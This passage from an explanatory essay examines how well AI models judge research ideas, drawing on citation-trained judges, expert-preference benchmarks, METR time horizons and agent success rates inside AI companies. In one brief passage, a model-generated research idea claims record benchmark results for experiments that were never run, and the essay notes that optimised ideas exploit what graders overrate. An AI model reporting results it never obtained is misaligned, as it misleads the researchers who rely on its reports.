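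Gong and colleagues object that citations build up over years and depend on the authors' connections and the journal's prestige. The tier of the journal a paper appears in records a decision made before any citations arrive. Journal tiers have their own biases, though, and Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit journals' preference for incremental work within the dominant approach.

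Citations may also become a worse label as scientists use AI to write. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) found, on one topic, that models from different companies tend to favour the same papers when choosing citations, and that titles and abstracts are enough to predict which ones. It did not detect this tendency in experts who chose from the same papers. If models choose more of the references, a judge trained on future citations will partly learn which papers other models tend to cite.

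### Knowing the outcome in advance

Scientific Judge reads abstracts, which usually report findings, so it mostly assesses finished work, whereas a scientist choosing a project has to judge an idea before there are results. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used a language model to extract the goal and the idea from computer science papers, leaving out the results. It excluded review articles because they summarise earlier work rather than propose something new. The trained model put 48.0% of papers in the correct one of five citation bands, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. If the extracted text contained no hints about the results, citations are partly predictable from the idea alone.

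A model may also remember from pretraining which papers became famous. To check this, researchers tested Scientific Judge on papers from September to December 2025, after the release of both Qwen3 models. The larger judge still improved from 69.6% to 81.4%, which is good evidence that it wasn't relying on memory. But the citation counts date from July 2026, when these papers were less than a year old, so the test measures how quickly a paper attracts attention and only weakly measures the long-term impact that the researchers define as scientific taste.

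### Research that nobody did

Leaving failed attempts out of papers also distorts citation labels. If five of 100 teams succeed with a risky topic and get 50 citations each, while 80 of another 100 succeed with a safe topic and get 20 each, a judge that compares published papers will learn to rate the risky topic higher. But the safe topic averages 16 citations per attempt, and the risky one 2.5. Matching papers by date and subfield doesn't help, because the 95 failures aren't in the data.

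Where experiments are cheap, a developer can fill this gap by running them, including ones that no scientist would have published. Bansal and colleagues did so on a small scale and found that the results depended little on which model wrote the code. Of 66 ideas that two models each carried out, 58 had nearly the same effect both times, so the labels mostly measure the idea rather than the model's coding. Wen and colleagues tested their system on 33 unpublished ideas that other researchers had already tried. It judged 21 of them correctly, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

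More past data doesn't prepare a model for a change in what a field values. Gong and colleagues trained a model to judge management research pitches, using papers from 2015 to 2020, and tested it on papers from after June 2025. It scored 46.7%, while the same model trained on recent papers scored 58.3%. The model trained on older papers rated about 50% too many pitches exceptional, which the researchers attribute to rising standards. Retraining can correct that kind of drift, but a change of approach is harder to handle, because the first papers to take the new approach look like ones that used to fail. A model trained on computer vision papers from the 2000s would probably have marked down neural networks, which took over the field after 2012.

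### Whether the proposed ideas are any good

The three models that assessed Scientific Thinker's ideas judged 84.4% of pairs of real papers correctly. They may be less accurate on ideas that a model has optimised against a similar judge, because optimisation tends to produce whatever a grader overrates.

As precautions, Kale and colleagues trained the judge and the idea generator on separate papers, and had three other models compare each generated idea with a published one that pursued the same goal. RL raised the share of ideas that a majority of these graders judged comparable in impact from 30.7% to 51.7%. The share rose under all three graders, but the final figure ranged from 19.9% under the strictest to 81.8% under the most lenient. One of the winning ideas, for detecting fake faces, came with a claim of record results on two benchmarks, though nobody had run the experiments. A grader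 that accepts such claims as true will rate a proposal with made-up results above an honest one.

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compared 200 research ideas proposed by two AI systems with papers published in the 30 months from June 2023. One system had first searched papers from before that date. An AI judge gave both systems almost the same average score, 7.44 and 7.40 out of ten, but 81% of the ideas from the system that searched the literature matched a later paper, compared with 42% of the other system's ideas. Among the ideas from the system that searched the literature, those the judge rated higher for novelty or impact tended to match less influential papers, or none.

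This is a warning about AI judges, but the method has problems too. The model that wrote the ideas was trained on data up to December 2023, so it may have reproduced ideas from some of the papers it seemed to anticipate. An idea that nobody pursued scores zero, however good it is, which partly explains why novel ideas did badly. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity.

The most direct test would be to carry out the ideas. The 33 unpublished ideas came from a study in which experts spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. If Scientific Thinker's ideas are better than the original model's about 80% of the time, testing 20 pairs would be enough for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Carrying out those 40 ideas would take about 4,100 hours, or two years' work for one person. This would replace a vote among language models with experimental results, although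 the results would show only which ideas worked, not which were important.

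## How well do frontier models judge research today?

Carrying out a model's ideas takes thousands of hours, so researchers usually test judgement in quicker ways. Some compare a model's choices with those of experts. Others compare its proposals with what scientists went on to publish, or ask a judge who knows how the work turned out. The results differ widely. On one test, most leading models of 2026 did no better than chance at predicting which research proposals experts would prefer. On another, which used a set of difficult moments from research at Anthropic, a model from the same year recommended a better course than the researchers had followed in 64% of cases.

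Part of the explanation is that the same idea can score well by one of these standards and badly by another. Suppose a model proposes an unfashionable experiment that would work. Experts may rate it poorly, and if nobody tries it, no later paper will resemble it. Experts may prefer a fashionable experiment that would fail, and dozens of later papers may resemble it. Somebody would have to run both to find out which was the better choice.

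### Predicting what experts prefer

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict experts' preferences between proposals for AI safety research. It starts with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have motivated each one, then wrote new proposals to answer such questions. After several rounds of selection, 135 proposals remained, three for each of 45 questions.

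Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (as good as a full-time researcher's). Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two in the other pair, who had not taken part in the same discussion.

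| Preferences between answers to the same question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |

At first the researchers agreed about as often as coin tosses would (50%). Discussion increased agreement only on the preferences that researchers felt strongly confident about afterwards. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9% one of them didn't know about earlier work. A conversation can correct such mistakes, but it is less likely to settle disagreements about how well a technique will work (23%) or how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility (21%). Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57% agreement, so the conversations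 did more than cancel out random errors.

The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals, including pairs that answer different questions. The correct answer for each pair is the preference of a researcher who was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. This filtering makes the answers more reliable but removes the close calls, which are a large part of real decisions about research. To estimate human accuracy, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from one of the researchers in the other discussion pair, and found that the correct proposal got the higher score 77% of the time.

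The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of five of the 19 models. The last three columns show accuracy on pairs that answer different questions, on pairs that answer the same question, and when the researchers hid the question.

| | All 92 pairs | Different questions, shown | Same question, shown | Same question, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 69 | 31 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 59 | 66 | 33 | 53 |
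| Claude Opus 5 | 51 | 52 | 22 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 49 | 28 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 47 | 22 | 56 |
| Researchers | 77 | 76 | 82 | – |

With only 92 pairs, the margin of error for a model that guesses is about

$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{92}}\approx0.10$$

or 10 percentage points either way. Fable 5's score is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing. It was also the best of 19 models, and if 19 models all guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average. The pairs overlap as well, since some proposals appear in ten of them, which makes the true margin somewhat larger.

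There is better evidence that Fable 5 has some ability. With longer reasoning, its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when comparing two proposals and from 46% to 58% when scoring one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both formats. On the 52 pairs without the four most repeated proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, a smaller gap than on the full test.

Fable 5 got 69% of pairs right when the two proposals answered different questions, not far below the researchers' 76%. It got only 31% right when both answered the same question, which is worse than guessing. In same-question pairs, models tend to prefer the proposal that answers the question more directly, although they, like the researchers, were told to judge the proposal itself. This habit matters less when the questions differ, because the model has to compare the proposals on some other basis. Hiding the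 question raised the average accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on the 18 same-question pairs. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some of the models' errors come from misunderstanding the task and not from bad judgement.

Models also seem able to recognise qualities that researchers value without using them in their own judgements. Baig and colleagues separately asked models which proposal in each pair was more novel. Claude Opus 4.8's answers correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.51), but hardly at all with its own (−0.04). A small amount of training might close this gap, but showing models examples of the researchers' scores and comments had mixed results. Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, while Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. Models often learned crude rules from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

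Even a model that always predicted researchers' shared opinion would not get a perfect score, because individual researchers sometimes disagree with that opinion. If each researcher agrees with it with the same probability $p$, and their errors are independent, two researchers agree with each other with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Setting this to 0.77 gives $p\approx0.87$, so such a model would score about 87%. By the same arithmetic, Fable 5 matches the shared opinion about 64% of the time.

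The shared opinion may not be right. One researcher supplied about 40% of the correct answers. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that the models had used little reasoning and could not search the web. The reader thought neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test is therefore closer to a quick first reading of applications than to a scientist's decision about what to work on for the next two years.

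### Choosing the authors' next step

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* gives models the goal and results of a machine learning paper and asks which of two directions the project should pursue next. That paper's authors, who have spent a long time on the subject, recommended one of the directions, and the other comes from a similar paper. The 80 pairs are based on 19 papers published after the models' stated training cutoffs.

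As in the main test of Scientific Judge, a model has to judge each pair correctly in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, scored between 45.0% and 67.5%. In a small pilot, ten people judged 23 of the pairs and chose the authors' direction 61% of the time, but they saw each pair in only one order.

The models' scores and the people's can be put on roughly the same scale. If a model picks the authors' direction in both orders on a share $a$ of pairs, and changes its answer with the order on a share $u$, its accuracy in a single order is $a+u/2$, because it picks the authors' direction exactly once on each pair where its answer changes. The reported ranges imply a single-order accuracy of 74% to 76% for the best model and 54% to 59% for the worst. People scored 61%, although they saw only some of the pairs. On this test, models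 from 2025 were about as good as people at guessing what the authors would recommend.

Picking the authors' direction may not take much scientific judgement. A rule that always chose the direction worded more like the paper would pick the authors' direction in 80% of pairs, more often than any of the models did. Authors may also list a direction because it is an obvious extension, not because they think it's the best use of their time. The paper treats disagreements with authors as preferences, not errors. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently chose the other direction over the authors'. The models often preferred to scale up a method or make it more general when the authors wanted to improve or apply it.

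### Predicting what a field will value

Other tests measure how well models predict the reception of finished papers. In an informal test in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 read summaries of 38 papers on RL for language models and tried to predict which had gathered citations fastest. All three did about equally badly. This was a hard version of the task because the papers were all on similar subjects and all had at least 20 citations. Later, models trained on citations did much better on broader collections of papers.

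Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, had ten models score 300 papers in physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, medicine and finance. The models had to match an index that runs from 0 to 100. Citations make up 29.5% of the index and the journal's standing 15.3%. The rest consists of five other measures, such as how far the text differs from earlier work and how many authors and countries took part. The main measure of error compares each model's score $p_i$ for a paper with the index value $g_i$:

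$$\text{relative error}=\frac{\sum_i|p_i-g_i|}{\sum_i g_i}$$

With access to bibliographic databases, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max had an error of 13% in physics and about 29% in chemistry and biology. Database access raised the accuracy scores of Fable 5 and three Qwen models from 20–33 out of 100 to 47–52. But the databases also gave the models each paper's citation count and journal, which together account for nearly half the index, and looking up citations doesn't require judging the paper.

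Models' scores had almost no correlation with the parts of the index meant to capture novelty and disruptiveness, with or without the databases. This could be a failure of the models or of the index. Those parts are computed automatically from reference lists, topic labels and distances between texts, and Gao and colleagues set the weights using only quantum physics papers. Without scores from human experts, we can't tell whether people would match the index any better. SciTaste-Bench is therefore weak evidence for or against models' scientific judgement.

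### Resembling later research

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' own research proposals with papers from January to August 2026. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025.

They measured the resemblance in two ways. For citations, they divided the number of papers that two documents both cite by the number that at least one of them cites. If a proposal cites 40 papers, a human paper cites 60, and 20 appear in both lists, the overlap is 20/80, or 25%. For ideas, a language model summarised each document's type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and a judge model decided which of these matched. Rare kinds of match, such as a shared approach, counted for more.

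The models reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. The human level is how closely the 2026 papers resembled one another. For ideas, it was only 11% to 14%, depending on the area, so the models' actual score was about 2%.

This comparison favours the human papers. A scientist writing in August 2026 could respond to work from January, while the models could search only papers published by the end of 2025. (Four of the six models came out in 2026 and may have seen some of the human papers in training, but this doesn't seem to have helped, because the two older models matched more human ideas.) Research groups also publish series of similar papers, which makes the human papers more alike. And none of the six models was a flagship of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The larger number of human papers doesn't explain the gap, however. When Zhong and colleagues had two of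 the models write as many proposals as there were human papers, the scores rose slowly and levelled off far below the human level.

The models came closest to human researchers in their choice of problem. In research on machine learning systems, one set of proposals from Meta's Llama 4 Scout matched the problem of 12.1% of human papers, compared with 28.3% for other human papers. The proposals matched the approach of only 1.3%, compared with 4.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much further behind on both, but it also did relatively better on problems. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is in turning a recognised problem into a concrete approach. This is surprising because the choice of problem gets the worst feedback, though matching a problem that other people chose is easier than knowing which problem deserves five years of work.

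Proposals that resemble later papers aren't necessarily good. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 of the proposals and 96 of the human papers without knowing which were which. Llama 4 Scout had matched more human ideas than any other model, but its proposals got the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100, compared with 49.5 for the human papers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had matched very few human ideas, but its proposals got 46.9 overall and scored higher than the human papers on soundness and contribution. Each model's average is based on only 16 proposals, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

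On average, the reviewers preferred the human papers. The gap was only 4 points for presentation, but 20 points for how likely the work was to succeed. It was 26 points for proposals that matched no human paper, which is some evidence that these were weak ideas and not opportunities that scientists had overlooked. However, the reviewers never saw anybody carry out the proposals, whereas scientists already knew whether their approach had worked when they published the human papers. The reviewers also recognised 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, which may have led them to give lower marks.

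An earlier trial by Baig and colleagues avoided this last problem. In December 2025 they entered two AI-written proposals, which they had picked from 40 and lightly edited, in a real selection meeting for Anthropic's fellowship. Nobody noticed that the proposals were AI-written, and they ranked 37th and last out of 74.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, object to scoring ideas against later papers because this rewards a model for matching the one direction research happened to take. In their test, every proposal must state in advance which observation would prove it wrong. They compared proposals from four leading models 1,200 times and got the same ranking in all 10,000 statistical resamples of the data. The ranking depended mostly on the quality of the proposed tests and measurements. The test is therefore a good way to compare models' experimental designs, but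 a proposal can be testable without being worth testing.

### Judging with hindsight

The most favourable result comes from Anthropic's test of 129 moments when a researcher was about to take a detour. Claude models suggested a better next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Testing a model only on moments when the human went wrong strongly favours the model. Say a researcher makes the right choice 90% of the time and a model does so 64% of the time, independently of the researcher. On the researcher's mistakes alone, the model will have the better answer 64% of the time, although its judgement is much worse overall. In this simple case, the score depends only on how good the model is. Such a score can track progress between models, which is how Anthropic uses it, but it can't show that a model has overtaken people.

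Anthropic's second set of moments, when the human had chosen well and the models won only about 20% of the time, allows a rough correction. If a share $q$ of all decisions are detours, the model's overall rate of better suggestions is

$$0.64q+0.20(1-q)$$

which reaches 50% only if $q$ is about 0.68. Researchers would have to go wrong in about two-thirds of their decisions for the model to win half the comparisons. The true threshold may be lower, because a suggestion that is identical to a good human choice can't beat it.

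The judge was another Claude model, which might be biased towards suggestions like its own. Anthropic ran the second set partly to check for this, and the low score there shows that the judge didn't simply favour Claude. But hindsight could also have biased the scores, because the judge was given the outcome of the human's choice, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion. The judge was therefore comparing a plausible plan with a known failure when the human had taken a detour, and with a known success when the human had decided well. This would raise the model's score on the first set and lower it on the second, which is the pattern Anthropic found.

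The improvement from 51% to 64% is harder to explain this way, because both models faced the same human choices. But the decisions came from investigations such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, where a researcher usually gets feedback within hours. If sparse feedback slows progress, models' research judgement should improve fastest on decisions like these.

### Running the experiments

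Experts can change their opinion of a research idea once someone has carried it out. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) recounts the best-known example. Chenglei Si and colleagues had found that expert reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. Other researchers then carried out ideas from the study, and the model's advantage disappeared. The reviewers had apparently liked something in the model's ideas that didn't hold up in experiments, and a model that perfectly predicted their initial ratings would have made the same mistake.

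METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. According to a profile of the organisation, *METR*, the model rediscovered four of them, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement what the model found. But the model judged ideas poorly, tested too few of its hypotheses and drew overconfident conclusions, and these weaknesses helped keep it from finding the fifth insight.

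METR's problem had a clear measure of success and gave fast feedback, which may have made it unusually suitable for AI. But the model had very little time, so it might have done better under normal conditions. Its strong result on the whole problem shows that a model can compensate for weak judgement when it can quickly find out which ideas work.

Kanke tested newer models in October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The models read seven papers on language processing from the previous two months and proposed sets of five small experiments based on them. For each experiment, they set a threshold that the result had to pass and estimated the probability that it would. They also ranked each set from most to least worth doing. Separate AI agents then tried to run every experiment, whatever its rank, and three models assessed the results.

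The proposals were fairly good. The assessors judged 194 of the 415 proposed experiments to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were much better at this than the two Claude models. For the same paper, the share of their experiments that went beyond it in a non-obvious way was on average 48 percentage points higher. The models that score highest on general tests of ability evidently differ in how they approach research.

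The models were worse at choosing among their own ideas. In 38% of cases, their first choice was the experiment that the assessors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment that the model wrote first worked about as well. The model's ranking did 3 points better, with a margin of error of more than 10. Models tended to write the most obvious experiment first and then rank it first, so it's unclear whether the ranking added any judgement.

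The models' forecasts were somewhat better than their rankings. Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The models scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often other experiments had passed. A fresh copy of the same model, which had read the paper and the proposals but done none of the planning, forecast about equally well. The models therefore gained no measurable advantage from the hours of searching and designing, which usually give a scientist a better feel for her own project.

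In this study, only AI models judged the experiments' value, and they did so after seeing the results. Two of these judges were also among the models tested. The study had no human comparison group. The tested models knew that every experiment would be run regardless of how they ranked them, so they may have put little effort into the ranking.

AI companies' own assessments are broadly consistent with these results. Anthropic judged its later model Mythos 5.1 to be well below its human researchers and engineers at AI research and development, though that work involves much more than judgement. Kanke also cites a METR review of AI agents inside four leading companies in early 2026, which found no evidence that any company relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

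## How large is the gap between checkable and open-ended work, and is it closing?

A model's score at choosing between research proposals can't be compared directly with its score on a programming test, because the two have different scales. The time people need for the same work provides a common unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. METR gives the model over a hundred software tasks and fits a curve to the results:

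$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\left(b\,(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\right)$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the time horizon, and $b$ sets how sharply success falls each time task length doubles. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it, since models usually finish several times faster than people. It also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

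### Software that a model can test for itself

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that models' time horizons were about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks when software work was easy and cheap to verify and needed few new ideas. He had expected a factor of 4, and thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 at the time was about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 (Lee, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). A time horizon 20 times that long would be 240 hours, or six working weeks.

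METR also scores its tasks automatically, so both sets of tasks in this comparison have a verifier. Greenblatt gives two reasons why models do so well on the convenient tasks. First, companies can train on them, both by rewarding success in RL and by choosing training methods that raise the score. Second, a model can write its own tests while working on a task, run them and keep fixing whatever fails, so a bad decision seldom ruins the result.

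Self-checking can lengthen a time horizon enormously even if the model gets no better at any single step. Suppose a program takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. If it never notices its mistakes, it will produce a correct program about 0.5% of the time. Now suppose that a test catches 95% of the mistakes, and the model repeats each step until it passes. The chance that a step ends up wrong falls from 10% to

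$$\frac{0.1\times0.05}{0.9+0.1\times0.05}\approx0.0055$$

and the model succeeds about 76% of the time. The length of program that it completes half the time rises from 6.6 steps to 125, which is 19 times longer. These numbers are invented, but they show that self-checking alone could produce a gap as large as the one Greenblatt describes.

He thinks self-checking matters more than training. Performance seemed to him to drop much further from tasks the model can check itself to tasks only the developer can check than from those to tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If he is right, a good part of the gap reflects working conditions rather than what models have learned. A scientist would also seem to have better judgement if she could find out every evening whether her project was still worth pursuing.

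Agents also do worse when a task needs new ideas, even if the results are easy to check. Greenblatt had agents work on two large software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years of labour, and estimates that they completed 3 to 12 months' worth. He also gave them a machine learning research task that was just as easy to check, but where people had already found most of the improvements. The agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress on it. They spent most of their time on small adjustments, and weren't very good at finding ideas, choosing between them or deciding how long to spend on each.

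When he tried to automate small safety research projects, the agents' poor judgement was the biggest obstacle. He could often compensate by making them do the project much more thoroughly, including a lot of work of little value. With this approach, the agents completed pieces of work that would take a person between a day and a few weeks.

Greenblatt also estimates that time horizons on tasks picked at random from AI companies' work are two to three times shorter than on METR's suite. Multiplying the two factors gives a gap of 40 to 60 times between the most convenient software tasks and ordinary work inside an AI company. Both factors are one researcher's estimates from the spring of 2026, and METR's figures have wide margins of error. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to over 20 hours (Thomas Kwa of METR,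 2026).

### What automatic tests leave out

Newer models have gone well beyond those levels. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. They are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, though METR still finds limits to their judgement.

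In METR's first work on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that models did much worse on messier tasks. They also found that the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are about a fifth as long as those it completes half the time.

AI systems also succeed less often when people judge the work as a whole. According to METR's *研究*, a Chinese-language list of its studies, an August 2025 comparison found that AI systems often wrote code that passed the automatic tests but wasn't ready to use, because of problems with formatting, code quality and the tests the systems had written. METR's *Notes* is the source of Reed's figure that maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass automatic tests. Even in programming, then, automatic tests cover only part of what people want, though extra work could probably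 fix many of these faults.

Automatic scoring also restricts which tasks METR can include. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: they involve no coordination with other agents, few require using a scarce resource sparingly, and few punish mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no guide to whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. This seems too strong, because models have also improved quickly on real paid projects. Still, each of these differences probably makes METR's tasks easier than research, where experiments cost money and a wrong turn can waste months.

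METR studied how much human work goes into improving results in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Over 82 recorded improvements, the training time fell from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

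METR then let six AI models continue from the 78th record, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. It calculated each model's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the model and people would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the model would achieve more than people for the same money. These horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, whereas people would have achieved about 4% with $10,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original.

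Anthropic reports what looks like the opposite result. It asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

Both tests measure training speed exactly, so ease of checking can't explain the difference. A 52-fold speedup is possible only if the starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, and the volunteers had already found most of the obvious improvements to NanoGPT. The models were extremely good at making known kinds of improvement and much worse at finding new ones. The models tested on NanoGPT are now several releases old, so their exact scores matter less than this contrast.

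### Success rates inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to report how well agents do on their staff's actual work. For *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI had an AI classifier estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

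OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. High-level planning made up a minimal share, although it had grown since January. A plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out, so this share would be small even if agents made many of the decisions. However, OpenAI says separately that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

In November the company published an update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October, agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied widely with the kind of work. The table combines figures from the update with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI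 уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others.

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
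| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Communication is nearer the top of this list and code nearer the bottom, although code should rank higher if ease of checking decided everything. The tasks surely differ in length and difficulty, and a short status report is easier to write than a change to a system that serves millions of users. Such a system is also hard to test properly, so software isn't always easy to check. Even so, these figures are a reason not to predict models' success from ease of checking alone.

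The September analysis covered only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish, and excluded those where the classifier was uncertain. That probably removed much of the work that depends most on judgement, because a poor choice of research question is harder to recognise from an agent's records than a failed training run.

OpenAI's staff gave more direct evidence about who came up with the ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the pretraining researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra credited people with all the core ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training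 and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

These recollections suggest that models are beginning to help choose the approach, at least in some areas. They come from only a few people, who may underrate how much an assistant contributed to their ideas. One pretraining researcher said he was better than the models at telling which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

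Anthropic reports more favourable figures. Its coding agent, Claude Code, had a 76% success rate in May 2026 on the most open-ended tasks staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. The company defines these tasks as problems without a clear specification, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Another Claude model judged whether each session had clearly succeeded without corrections.

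In Anthropic's example of such a task, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tried one setting after another until it found the debugging option responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours and would normally have taken two to three days.

Nobody told Claude how to find the fault, but anyone could see whether the jobs had stopped crashing. If this example is typical, "open-ended" here means that the method was left open, though the result was easy to check. The 50-point rise is therefore strong evidence that agents have become much better at working without detailed instructions, but weaker evidence about work whose value is hard to establish. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals, in both engineering and research. The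 kinds of task that staff delegated may also have changed over the six months.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

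### How long a task can agents complete reliably?

Ramez Naam thinks the companies' data discredit the time-horizon charts. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he finds that the length of task agents can complete 80% of the time is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Estimates derived from Epoch's capability index are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had predicted.

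Applying METR's curve to OpenAI's published success rates gives a similar result. For the two groups of tasks, the calculation below uses lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Length completed half the time | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
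| Length completed 80% of the time | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The length of task that agents could complete with 50% success doubled about every five months, while the length they could complete with 80% success hardly changed. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the last row extrapolates the curve to tasks much shorter than those used to fit it. But Naam's main observation doesn't seem to be just a result of his method. At least on this evidence, agents have become much more likely to succeed at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

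The size of Naam's gap is less certain. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume such an expert, the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps could shrink to about threefold and fourfold, close to Greenblatt's estimate for in-house work. The estimates from Epoch's index are also extrapolations. The longest 80% time horizon on Naam's METR chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure.

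The 80% mark is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, such as those with contradictory instructions or broken tools. If one in ten tasks of every length is impossible, correcting for this raises the October figure in the table from 16 minutes to 26. Naam makes a similar adjustment and his conclusions don't change, but nobody knows exactly how large the adjustment should be.

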